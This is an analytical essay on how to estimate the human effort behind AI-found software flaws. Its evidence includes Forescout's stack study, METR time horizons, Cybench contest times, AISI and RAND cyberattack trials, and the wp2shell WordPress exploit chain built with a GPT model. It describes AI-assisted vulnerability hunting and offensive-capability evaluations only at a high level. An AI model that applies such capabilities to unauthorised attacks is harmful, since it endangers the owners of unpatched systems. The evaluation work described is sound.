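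Those are the figures from a study that the cybersecurity firm Forescout published in November 2026. It built a system around Claude models and searched ten TCP/IP stacks, the software that lets devices communicate over a network. According to Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch*, the system confirmed 99 flaws, including 33 of the 82 known ones that Forescout used for comparison. The simple estimate of the total is the product of the two catches divided by the overlap:

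82 × 99 / 33 = 246

People and the system together had found 82 + 99 − 33 = 148 different flaws, so about 98 would remain undiscovered. Chance alone makes the estimated total of 246 uncertain by about 50 either way.

The formula assumes that both searches covered the same flaws, which is doubtful here. Forescout's earlier manual investigation, Project Memoria, had studied only seven of the ten stacks. If the 82 known flaws are all in those seven, then the flaws the system found in the other three should not count. If there were 30 of those, for example, the system's total would fall to 69, and the estimate for the seven stacks would be 82 × 69 / 33, or about 171. Both searches also need to have covered the same versions of the software. Forescout reported 54 of the 66 new flaws to developers because it believed they still affected the latest versions, which suggests that some of the other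 12 exist only in older code.

The formula also assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. If some flaws are easy for both people and the system, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. Suppose people found 50 easy flaws and the system found 60, with 30 in common, while people found 32 hard flaws and the system found 39, with three in common. The totals are still 82, 99 and 33. Applying the formula to each group separately gives 100 easy flaws and 416 hard ones, or 516 altogether, more than twice the original estimate.

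If people and the system are good at different things, the error goes the other way. Forescout's system was best at finding memory errors in code that handles network traffic, and did worse on flaws of logic or design, such as supposedly random values that an attacker can predict. Memoria had found both kinds. Forescout's *Vulnerability Research* lists AMNESIA:33, a set of 33 memory-corruption flaws, and NUMBER:JACK, a set that comes from poorly chosen starting numbers for connections. If 20 of the 82 known flaws were of a kind that the system could not detect, the estimate for the kinds it could detect would be 62 × 99 / 33 = 186, and the overlap could not be used to estimate how many of the other kind remain.

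The two searches were not independent either. Forescout wrote 32 scanning rules for the system with the help of records from earlier investigations, so people had partly taught it to look for the kinds of mistake they had already found. Claude may also have learned about some of the 82 flaws from published descriptions. Both would increase the overlap and make the estimated total too small. If the system found ten of the 33 shared flaws only because of this help, the estimate would be 82 × 89 / 23, or about 317.

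The overlap itself is more reliable than any of these totals. People had already found a third of the flaws the system found, so those were within human reach. The system missed 49 flaws that people had found, so neither search found everything the other did.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of human effort, because we know something about how much attention the code had received, which is rare. Memoria included about nine months of manual code analysis. The same team would need about 22 months on average to find any given one of the system's flaws, if its earlier work covered all the code in question, produced all the known flaws and caught a third of what the system later found, and if its chance of success stayed constant over time. Leaving out the three stacks that Memoria did not study would lower this estimate. But the 66 new flaws may be harder to find than the 33 old ones,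 which would raise the estimate for the new ones.

People who have read a piece of code can miss a flaw that a model then finds. In an earlier Forescout test, AI models found four new flaws in OpenNDS, a program that manages access to wireless networks. One was in code that Forescout's researchers had already analysed by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026).

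### Ninety hours against nine months

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* takes its headline from Forescout's own comparison. The 90 hours consist of about ten hours of automated analysis and 80 hours of validation, in which the researchers tested and reviewed the suspected flaws. The system produced 362 findings, or 312 without duplicates, and only 99 were real. Infosecurity Magazine also quotes a cost of $2.58 per finding, which is $935 divided by all 362. The cost per confirmed flaw is about $9.40, excluding the 80 hours of validation and the cost of running the software to test the suspected flaws.

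Nine months is calendar time, and we don't know how many people were working. One full-time person would put in about 1,400 hours, which would make the AI-assisted search 16 times faster. With four people, it would be more than 60 times faster. The 90 hours also exclude building the system, writing its rules, setting up software to run the tests and refining the agents' instructions. The researchers had learned much of what they needed for this during Memoria, so some of the nine months should arguably count toward the AI-assisted search as well.

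The amount of code differed too. Forescout's *Project Memoria* reports 97 flaws in 14 stacks over 18 months, while the new study covered ten stacks. The system also found only 40% of the known flaws, so the results of the manual work were not reproduced in 90 hours. Two thirds of the flaws it did find were new, but the researchers using it already knew what mistakes to expect in this kind of software.

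## How long do people take when they are timed?

Forescout's nine months of manual work is only a loose measure of human effort. The most direct way to measure search effort is a blind replay. People search the same material without knowing the answer, and someone records whether and when they find it.

### Designing a blind replay

The organisers of a blind replay of Java4Shell would first choose a reference searcher. They might recruit ten security researchers who regularly read machine code, allow them fuzzers but no AI, and exclude anyone who had read about the flaw. They would give everyone OpenJDK as it stood before the repair, block access to later versions, and allow 40 hours. They would log every report, right or wrong, and how long the researcher had worked before making it.

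As in the test with old medical scans, some of the material should have no known serious flaw, so that the organisers can count false alarms. The reviewers should know this, because people who are sure there is a flaw will keep looking long after an ordinary auditor would have stopped.

The organisers then have to set the hint level, which is how much they tell searchers at the start about the location or nature of the answer. Giving reviewers only the Base64 decoder would test how detectable the flaw is. The full search effort could be measured by giving them all of OpenJDK, but most would probably run out of time, and some would find other flaws instead. Hiding the decoder among 20 similar components is a compromise that ten people might manage in a week.

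### Thirty reviewers and one web application

A 2013 study came fairly close to this design. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, describes how researchers hired 30 web developers, rather than specialist bug hunters, to review a small content management system (a program for running a website). The program had seven known vulnerabilities of three common kinds, so the researchers could count how many each reviewer missed.

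No reviewer found all seven flaws. Their effectiveness was low and varied a lot, and neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. So "a developer with ten years' experience" is a poor description of a reference searcher. A better description would be based on how the person did in a short trial on other code with known flaws.

Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a readiness to report anything suspicious. The time spent checking their reports should count as part of the search effort. If a reviewer finds the flaw in 10 hours but also submits 15 false alarms that take two hours each to rule out, the total effort is 40 hours.

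### Ten professionals on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger search. The researchers paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The professionals had access for four days and were asked to work at least ten hours. Several AI agents searched the same network, including ARTEMIS, which the researchers had built.

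The ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities in total, and each found between 3 and 13. Most of the professionals found the same two, but most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people. Eight of the ten found a weakness that let them take control of Windows machines through a remote-access device.

We can convert these shares to rough search times, as with the photograph experiment. If a share s of people find a flaw within ten hours, the average time to find it is −10 / ln(1 − s) hours. This gives about 6 hours for the flaw that eight of the ten people found, and about 95 hours for a flaw that only one found.

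The second figure is probably too low, because nobody counted the flaws that all ten people missed. Suppose the network contained 300 obscure flaws, and each person had a 1% chance of finding any given one. Ten people would then find about 29 of them, and nearly all of those would be found by only one person. Each would appear to take 95 hours to find, although the true average is close to 1,000 hours. This was less of a problem for the Berkeley researchers, because they had a list of known flaws before anyone started looking.

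One of the flaws shows that a problem can look hard in a trial only because the tool was awkward. Six of the ten professionals found a weakness in a server that administrators use to control machines remotely. An older server had the same weakness, but none of the ten found it there because modern browsers wouldn't load a page with such outdated encryption. ARTEMIS works from a command line, so the browser restriction didn't stop it, and it found the flaw. The six who had found the weakness on the first server clearly knew enough to find it on the older one, and probably would have done so quickly with a different tool.

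It was also hard to tell how long the professionals had worked. Lin and colleagues measured active time by typing, but this did not correlate with success because some people started an automatic scan and came back later for the results. The top scorer had studied the network from outside before the official start. Eight of the ten professionals raised no false alarms. The better of the two versions of ARTEMIS came second overall, with nine valid reports out of 11.

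Lin and colleagues say most professional tests last one or two weeks, so ten hours was short. Even so, paying the participants cost $20,000, at least 100 times what Calif spent on AI for Java4Shell. That may be one reason companies that announce an AI discovery don't usually pay ten people to repeat the search.

### When nearly everyone fails

A trial can also be too hard for its participants. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) commissioned RAND to test how much AI helps people below expert level carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the result. The 157 participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of steps that make up a whole attack. Half of them, chosen at random, could use AI models from 2025.

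Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with more technical skill, but the effects on completion were generally not statistically significant. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

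That speed ratio leaves out everyone who failed. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, but the people who finish may differ between groups. If AI helps some weaker novices finish when they would otherwise have given up, their slow times count in the AI group's average, while similar people in the other group don't finish and aren't counted. The real speed-up could then be larger than 2.2, but so few people finished that there could also be no speed-up.

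In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), the participants had eight hours. AI agents later solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. We can't say how many times faster than a person the agents were, because for most participants we know only that eight hours was not enough.

These times are censored, like the lifetimes of flaws that nobody has found yet. Many censored times can still be informative, as repeated failures to make an invention are in patent law. If 50 people each worked on a problem for eight hours and all failed, and the chance of success was the same in every hour, people like them would probably need more than 133 hours on average. But for people who lack a necessary skill, more hours hardly help until they have learned it.

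### Counting the people who gave up

An invented trial shows how much the treatment of failures matters. Ten reviewers each have up to 40 hours to find the same flaw. Four of them find it, after 6, 10, 18 and 30 hours. One gives up after 12 hours and another after 20. The other four work the full 40 hours without finding it.

The four successful reviewers took 16 hours on average, but this underestimates the human time because it leaves out the six who stopped before finishing. Four of those six spent two and a half times as long and found nothing. Averaging all ten people's hours gives 25.6 hours, which is still too low because it treats those six as if they had finished when they stopped.

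A survival curve correctly uses the data from all ten people. It shows the share of reviewers who would still not have found the flaw after a given time. Whenever someone finds it, we multiply that share by the fraction of people still searching who did not find it at that moment. When someone gives up, the share stays the same, but the next calculation includes one fewer person.

| Hours worked | What happens | Searching until then | Share still without the flaw |
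|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | One finds it | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
| 10 | One finds it | 9 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% |
| 12 | One gives up | 8 | 80% |
| 18 | One finds it | 7 | 80% × 6/7 = 69% |
| 20 | One gives up | 6 | 69% |
| 30 | One finds it | 5 | 69% × 4/5 = 55% |
| 40 | Time runs out for four | 4 | 55% |

By this estimate, about 45% of such reviewers would find the flaw within 40 hours, so the median time is longer than 40 hours, but the trial can't show how much longer.

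To get an average, we have to assume something about the time after hour 40. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the average search takes the total hours worked divided by the number of successes. The ten reviewers worked 256 hours and had four successes, so the average is 64 hours, four times the figure from the successes alone. With so few successes, the data fit any average from about 25 to 235 hours.

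The curve also depends on the assumption that the two people who gave up had the same prospects as those who continued. People often give up because they are stuck. If neither would have found the flaw by hour 40, the success rate would be 40% instead of 45%. The difference is small here but could be large in a trial where most people leave early.

### METR's successful contractors

Benchmarks for AI agents have produced most of the recent data on human times. METR, a research nonprofit, gives people and agents the same tasks and uses the human time as a measure of difficulty. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, model an agent's chance of success as

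p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon and β is how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With β = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of attempts at half-hour tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks.

For most tasks, t is the geometric mean of the times of people who succeeded. The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product, which gives less weight to very slow times than an ordinary average does. In the invented trial, t would be about 13 hours, even lower than the ordinary average of 16. For the main set of tasks, METR kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460.

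Kwa and colleagues left out failed attempts because some contractors lacked the expertise for a task and others seemed to get bored or interrupted. METR's pay scheme also made it worthwhile to guess quickly or give up and move on to an easier task. But they acknowledge that counting only successes makes tasks look shorter, especially the long ones, where the success rate is often below half. When they calculated a time horizon for the contractors as they would for AI agents, it came to about an hour and a half, although METR would pay for up to eight hours per task. They think this time horizon is artificially low because of the incentives.

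METR's times are too long for some purposes because the contractors, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, were new to the material. On a few real problems in METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

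Anyone estimating how long a vulnerability would take to find has to decide which of these people to imagine searching for it. An outside researcher opening OpenJDK for the first time resembles a METR contractor, while someone who has worked on its decoders for years resembles a maintainer. The experienced developer might need a small fraction of the outsider's time, or might never look at the code with an attacker in mind.

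General skill matters as well as familiarity. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) gives average solution times by skill level for five hacking-contest tasks. On one of them, beginners took 3 hours, intermediate players about 1.7 hours and experts about 37 minutes. These averages again cover only people who solved the task, and three of the five tasks have no beginner time.

An agent's time horizon can't be used to infer how long a person would have taken to make the same discovery. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third. If such an agent solves a problem, a person could need much more or much less time than the agent's horizon to solve it.

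### First-blood times

Hacking contests are an easier source of human times. In a capture-the-flag contest, each task contains at least one deliberate weakness, and a team proves it has exploited the weakness by submitting a secret string called the flag. The organisers record when the first team succeeds, which players call first blood. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) used first-blood times to rate the difficulty of 40 tasks from four contests. The times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

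These are the times of the fastest team, which may be far from typical. Suppose the median team would need 10 hours for a task, and about two thirds of teams would take between 5 and 20. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, the first of 150 teams will typically finish in about 1 hour and 40 minutes, while the first of five will take about four and a half hours. The same task would therefore look almost three times easier in the larger contest.

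Most teams in a contest also leave at least one task unsolved, so their times on those tasks are censored, and first-blood records omit them. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* reports that 19 of the 150 active human teams in one contest solved all 20 tasks.

It is also hard to convert a team's time into person-hours. Five people who work together on a task for two hours have spent ten person-hours on it. But a team may divide the tasks among its members, or finish others before starting this one, in which case the recorded time includes time when nobody was working on it. Those delays make the recorded time too long, but counting only the fastest team makes it too short. The second effect is probably larger for a popular contest.

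Human times that are too short make an AI look weaker than it is, so using the fastest time instead of a typical one can change conclusions considerably. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used Cybench's first-blood times as the main reference for estimating how long people need for other contest tasks. The best models of mid-2025 had an estimated horizon of about six minutes, roughly a tenth of what METR had found for software engineering. A reader objected that first blood records the fastest group rather than a typical expert, and Peters agreed that this could explain much of the gap.

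Peters later founded Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, which repeated the work with ten security professionals. Its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work on tasks matched to each person's skills. The resulting times are therefore closer to those of a suitable specialist than to those of a contest winner or an average professional. Matching gives shorter times than assigning tasks at random would, which is appropriate if the reference searcher is a specialist. Some of the times are estimates, however. 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452* describes the data as completion records together with time estimates that the professionals calibrated.

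The study covered 291 tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models had a horizon of about three hours when they could process two million tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word). When one of them, GPT-5.3 Codex, could process ten million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The human times were the same in both cases, so a horizon also depends on how much computing the testers allow.

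### What a contest player already knows

A contest player knows that the task has a solution, but an auditor doesn't know whether the code contains a flaw, and this affects when each stops looking. Suppose a program has 40 components, one of which contains a flaw that takes five hours to notice. A contest player who receives only that component needs five hours. An auditor who gives every component five hours, in random order, needs about 100 hours on average. An auditor who moves on after two hours per component will never find the flaw.

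Contest players also know roughly where to look. In one Cybench task, the player has to get past a login page that uses one-time passwords. The task names the server and supplies eight files, two of which contain the weaknesses. But players have to exploit the weakness as well as find it, so their times cover more than the search.

Knowing that a flaw exists helps even when the code stays the same. Software developers who miss a common kind of vulnerability in a code review often find it on a second reading after being warned about it, though many still miss it. Lin and colleagues tested hints on the agent ARTEMIS, using four flaws that people had found and it had missed. They ran it with five levels of hint, for up to two hours each. It found one flaw, which exposed a database of passwords, only with the fullest hint. It found another, which allowed forged email, with each of the three fullest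 hints but not with the other two. They ran each combination of flaw and hint only once, and nobody gave the same hints to people, so we can't calculate from these results how much less time people would need with hints.

When METR measures the length of a task, it deliberately excludes the kind of effort that makes up most of a vulnerability search. METR says that finding needles in a haystack of ten million words would not count as one long task, because many people could divide up the haystack. By that definition, a flaw that takes two hours to notice in the right file is a two-hour task, even if an auditor would have to read 500 other files first. This definition suits a test of whether an agent can do long, connected work. But an agent with a two-hour horizon could, by reading all the files in parallel, find a flaw that would take a person 1,000 hours to find.

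### Few measured times beyond a working day

In January 2026 METR published a larger set of tasks, including 31 that should take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. The earlier set had measurements for six of its 14 long tasks, so the number of measured long tasks fell. METR's page of current results, updated in May 2026, has no newer count. METR warns there that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

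AISI has also timed few people on its longest security tasks, the six rated at eight to 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Across all its security tasks, AISI timed experts on over a third and used experts' estimates for the others, according to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

Most of the machine findings that people argue about are outside the range of times that have been measured. No timed task is long enough to check the claim that work like Java4Shell used to take top-tier hackers weeks or months. Measuring such times would be expensive. Ten specialists working for a month each would spend about 1,670 hours on a single flaw, roughly two thirds of the 2,529 hours of human work that METR recorded for its entire original set of 170 tasks. Many attempts would also end before the person found the flaw, which would give only a minimum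 time.

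## How far can expert estimates and exploit prices be trusted?

Hardly anyone has timed people on searches that last weeks, so people usually ask an expert how long one would take, or look at what somebody would pay for the result. Both kinds of evidence exist for wp2shell, the attack that let a stranger take over a standard WordPress site. The researcher who found it has said what he thinks people could have done without AI. Exploit brokers, who buy working attacks and resell them, often to governments, were reportedly offering a price for a similar attack.

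### How Adam Kues found the attack

Kues describes the search in Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). RCE, or remote code execution, means running your own commands on someone else's server. OpenAI had published the instructions its model GPT-5.6 Sol used to solve a famous mathematical problem, the cycle double cover conjecture. Kues adapted them for finding vulnerabilities and gave the Ultra version of the model a copy of WordPress. He told it to use up to four agents at a time and to spend at least six hours before giving up. He had deleted the code's change history because, in his experience, models search it for hints.

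When Kues came back, the model had reported a flaw that let anyone read a site's database without logging in. He doubted it, so he set up a fresh WordPress site and asked the model for the administrator's email address, which it produced within a couple of minutes. He then asked whether the flaw could lead to full control of the site, and about four hours later the model had a complete attack. The work took just over ten hours in total and used half of a week's allowance on a $200 subscription, or about $25 by Kues's estimate.

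Both the ten hours and the half week of subscription usage are hard to interpret. If the last part took four hours, the first took about six. Kues had asked for at least six, so the model may have found the flaw much sooner and kept checking it. Four agents were running at once, so ten hours could also mean up to 40 agent-hours. Subscriptions are much cheaper than paying for each use. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) valued a week of their own subscription usage at about $1,200 at list prices in *AgentTime*, a study of how well AI agents judge time. At that rate, Kues's half week would be worth about $600, though their plans and models may have differed from his.

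Kues also told the model that WordPress contained a vulnerability of this kind, although he did not know whether it did. In a fair comparison, the human searcher would get the same assurance.

A month later, the company's head of content and communications gave the researcher more of the credit. According to Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026), Kues had to know where to look, direct the model and check its results. His published instructions only partly support this. They name WordPress and list general kinds of weakness to explore, but they do not mention the batch feature, where the main flaw was, so the model chose that part of the program itself.

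### Ten hours, or weeks and months?

Kues writes that he is completely confident that no researcher working without AI could have found the flaws and built the full attack in ten hours. This sets only a minimum for the time a human would need, since it would be true whether a good researcher needed 15 hours or two years.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* says that the attack would have taken a person "weeks, if not months", but gives no source for this figure. Kues may well agree with it, but he did not say so, and readers may think he did because the article quotes his sentence immediately afterwards.

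Other practitioners make similar estimates. Ryan A. (2026), in *The WordPress Chain Massacre*, describes an attack by Calif that starts where wp2shell ends and takes over the whole server. Calif built it with Codex in under an hour. Ryan A. thinks a skilled operator would usually need a few weeks, but that figure doesn't come from anyone actually doing the work.

In a more cautious and more useful claim, Kues also says he is not sure that a researcher who already had the first flaw could have built the rest of the attack in ten hours. He understood the database flaw fairly easily, but understanding the later steps took him much longer than the four hours the model had spent building them. His first idea, stealing passwords or reset keys from the database, would not normally have worked, because WordPress stores them only in scrambled form.

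Kues's difficulty in understanding the attack is good evidence that the later steps were hard for an expert, but we can't infer from it how many hours they would have taken. Building the attack could have taken less time than he spent understanding it, because people who build an attack themselves test each piece as they go, and may find that easier than working out what somebody else's pieces do. It could also have taken more, because they have to try many pieces that turn out not to fit.

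Other teams rebuilt the attack quickly once they knew where to look. WordPress released its patch on July 17, and Wordfence saw the first probing of the batch feature at 23:29 UTC that day and a clear attempt to attack the database 13 minutes later. Kues says that Calif and another firm, Hacktron, had reproduced the full chain by the time he published his account on July 20, so they needed three days at most, including the hard part. This does not contradict Kues, because three days leaves time for far more than ten hours of work. The teams may also have used AI, as Calif did for its own follow-up.

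Even someone who could have built the whole attack might never have tried. PentesterLab (2026) points out that a researcher could easily have stopped at the first flaw, classified it as a way around a permission check and moved on. An estimate of weeks or months assumes the researcher would have kept going after finding something already worth reporting.

### An estimate in four stages

An estimator can make these assumptions visible by dividing the search into stages and estimating each separately. For wp2shell, a researcher would have to choose where to look, notice that the batch feature mixes up requests, find a place where the mix-up does damage, and escalate from reading the database to controlling the site.

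The hours in the table are invented to illustrate the method. The reference searcher is an experienced web security researcher who knows PHP, the language WordPress is written in. They have the usual tools but no AI, and are looking for any serious attack on WordPress that needs no login. One in ten such researchers would take less time than the low figure, half would take less than the middle figure, and nine in ten would take less than the high figure.

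| Stage | Low (hours) | Middle (hours) | High (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing where to look, including time spent on other parts of WordPress | 10 | 80 | 640 |
| Noticing the mix-up | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Finding where it matters | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| Escalating to control of the site | 20 | 120 | 720 |
| Simple sum of the column | 36 | 224 | 1,456 |
| Whole search | about 110 | about 330 | about 1,400 |

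The last two rows differ because adding up the figures for each stage doesn't give the figures for the whole search. To finish in 36 hours, a researcher would have to be lucky at all four stages. The sum of the middle figures is also too low, because a stage can run over its middle figure by hundreds of hours but can't run under it by more than that figure. The last row assumes that the logarithms of the times follow bell curves and that luck at one stage doesn't affect the others. If a WordPress specialist would be faster at every stage, the true range is wider.

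The middle estimate of 330 hours, about eight weeks of working time, doesn't support "weeks, if not months", because the inputs are made up. If every figure were divided by four, the middle estimate would be about two weeks, and the figures would fit Kues's claim about ten hours just as well.

The table is more useful for finding out which stages matter. If we keep the other stages at their middle figures and raise only the time for noticing the mix-up from low to high, the simple sum rises from 218 hours to 248. Doing the same for choosing where to look raises it from 154 to 784, and for escalating, from 124 to 824. With inputs like these, the total depends almost entirely on choosing where to look and escalating. Yet people who argue about whether a human could have found a bug usually argue about the faulty lines, which belong to the noticing stage.

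The stages also let a reader adjust the estimate for a researcher who starts or stops at a different point. A researcher told to check the batch feature would skip the first row. One who stopped after reporting the database flaw would skip the last row, leaving 104 hours at the middle figures.

### How estimated times compare with measured ones

METR (2026) compared estimates of how long a person would need for some of its tasks with the times people later took to complete them. It concluded that about 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length, so a task estimated at eight hours could easily take two hours or 32. A single timed attempt is only slightly more reliable, since about 80% of those are within a factor of three. Getting a much better figure requires timing several people.

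The error for a finding like wp2shell is probably larger. None of METR's tasks is longer than 30 hours, and the check covers only tasks that somebody managed to finish. Kwa and colleagues explain that METR also uses estimates for tasks where no timed attempt succeeded, and those estimates can't be checked this way. Even if the error were no worse than a factor of four, an estimate of eight weeks could mean anything from two weeks to about seven months.

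METR also thinks that most of its longest tasks take less time than listed. When estimates are uncertain, the highest ones are more likely to be too high. Suppose 90 tasks truly take four hours and ten take 16. Suppose also that one estimate in ten is four times too high and one in ten is four times too low. Then 17 tasks will be listed at 16 hours, and nine of those will really take four. Similarly, when many experts comment on many AI discoveries, the longest estimates are more likely than the others to be too long.

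Some of METR's other choices matter much less. METR (2026) says that using an ordinary average of people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. Errors also matter less for trends. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, models' time horizons would be too, but the time those horizons take to double would stay the same. Rough estimates can therefore be good enough to show how fast AI is improving even if they are poor evidence about a single bug.

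The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also uses estimates for its longest exercises. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours, or about 38 minutes a step on average. Random errors in the steps would largely cancel out in the total. But if an estimator imagines too fast a person and guesses 15 minutes too low on every step, the total will be eight hours too low. AISI also warns that experts' estimates for the shorter tasks it has not timed could be too high or too low.

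### "This would have taken me much longer without AI"

Kues and Ryan A. are comparing work they did with AI to how the same work would have gone without it. People can misjudge this even right after finishing. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

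Newer tools probably do save time. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the original trial (the range ran from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for newly recruited developers. METR thinks the true savings could be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most tended to drop out of the experiment. It also repeats that developers' own reports can be quite unreliable. In a May survey of technical workers, METR (2026) found that people typically believed AI had made them three times as fast.

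An error of the size found in the 2025 trial would hardly matter for Calif's second WordPress attack. Three weeks of full-time work is 120 hours, so Ryan A.'s estimate implies a speed-up of more than a hundredfold. If he overestimated by a factor of 1.5, or even four, the speed-up would still be more than 25-fold. However, METR's developers were judging tasks they had just done in code they knew well, while Ryan A. was imagining several weeks of work that nobody did, so his error could be larger.

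### Asking a model instead

Language models can also be asked to estimate how long a person would need. AgentTime mainly tested whether agents can predict their own running time. They usually overestimated it, and the typical error ranged from a factor of 2.6 for Claude Fable 5.1 to 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko instead asked how long other workers would take. Claude Fable 5's estimates for a skilled human professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times as long. The study did not check these estimates against how long people actually took.

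Fable 5 estimated that rebuilding LuaJIT, a system that runs programs in the language Lua, would take it 480 minutes and a human 240,000, or about two years of full-time work. The models sometimes named the program's original creator, so they may have been recalling how long the original project took rather than working out how long the task would take someone now. If so, a model asked about wp2shell might repeat the "weeks, if not months" reported in the press.

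In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 how long experts would need for the hacking-contest tasks in Cybench, and compared the answers with recorded human times. The models put the tasks in roughly the right order, but their estimates were consistently too long, perhaps partly because Cybench's times are those of the fastest team. On a set of programming tasks that people had sorted by length, the models' estimates were too close together to separate the long tasks from the short ones well.

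Liu and colleagues got better results by ignoring what models say about difficulty and looking at what they can do. Their method first works out how difficult each task is for AI from which models succeed at it and which fail. It then uses METR's human times to convert difficulty into hours:

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. On Cybench, 92% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time, counting only tasks that at least one model had solved.

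This method treats a task that many models solve as a short one for people too. That works on average for benchmarks, but it assumes the answer for a disputed discovery like wp2shell, which people argue about because they suspect it was much easier for a model than for a person.

### How to get better estimates from experts

Experts usually give a single number, such as "two months", which doesn't show how sure they are. It is better to ask how many of 100 suitable researchers would have the whole attack after 10, 40, 200 and 1,000 hours. An expert who answers 0, 3, 25 and 60 agrees with Kues, puts the median time between 200 and 1,000 hours, and expects 40 of the researchers to still not have the attack after 1,000 hours.

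Estimates from several people help a great deal if the people make different mistakes. If four experts' estimates each have an 80% chance of being within a factor of four of the truth, and their errors are independent, the geometric mean of the four has about an 80% chance of being within a factor of two. If all four experts have read the same article, their errors are no longer independent, and four estimates may be hardly better than one. Experts should therefore write down their estimates before discussing them.

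In the Delphi method, experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes a Delphi study with cybersecurity experts that supplied numbers for models of AI-assisted attacks. Its researchers also tried using language models as the experts, because critics often say that careful risk estimates take too much work to produce on a large scale. Simulated experts take less work to consult, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. With human panels, the organisers should keep the first round of answers, since agreement in the second may come from deference.

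Experts also need to find out how accurate they have been. An organiser can mix in ten tasks with known human times and ask for ranges that should contain the truth 80% of the time. If only five of an expert's ten ranges do, they are too narrow, and the organiser can widen that expert's other ranges before using them. The tasks should resemble the real question, because someone who judges two-hour contest tasks well may judge two-month searches poorly. Knowing about past errors may make people more careful. In METR's May survey, its own staff reported the smallest increase in the value of their work from AI of any group studied, and METR suspects this was because they remembered the 2025 result.

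It is hard to find judges who know enough and have no stake in the answer. Searchlight Cyber sells a service that warns customers about flaws like wp2shell, and its August article advertises that customers heard about this one two days early. The company has a reason to present the attack as remarkable and its researcher as indispensable. Kues's estimate may still be right, and he gave more detail about his search than most discoverers do. But an estimate from a WordPress auditor at a firm with nothing to sell on the subject would be stronger evidence.

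Ideally, such an auditor should not have seen the answer. Dividing a finding into stages makes that easier, because an auditor can know about one stage without knowing about the next. Before publication, Searchlight Cyber could have shown five outside experts only the database flaw and asked how long they would need to gain control of a site, or whether they thought it was possible. Each expert could then have spent two days trying. These attempts would have taken 80 person-hours in total and directly tested Kues's more cautious claim.

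### Prices as a measure of effort

Prices look more objective than opinions because somebody has to put money behind them. In 2002 the computer scientist Stuart Schechter, who later co-wrote the study of old flaws in OpenBSD, proposed measuring a program's security by its cost to break, the amount someone would have to spend to find a new flaw in it. An open reward can roughly indicate that cost, because finding a flaw probably costs more than the reward pays while it goes unclaimed, and less once somebody claims it.

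The price most often quoted for an attack like wp2shell is $500,000. Infosecurity Magazine says that brokers are reportedly willing to pay up to that amount, so it is the top of an offer and not the price of a sale. To turn it into hours, we need to know what an hour costs and how likely a search is to succeed. If a search has a chance p of producing something that sells for price X, and each hour costs w, it is worth starting only if it takes fewer hours than

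p × X / w

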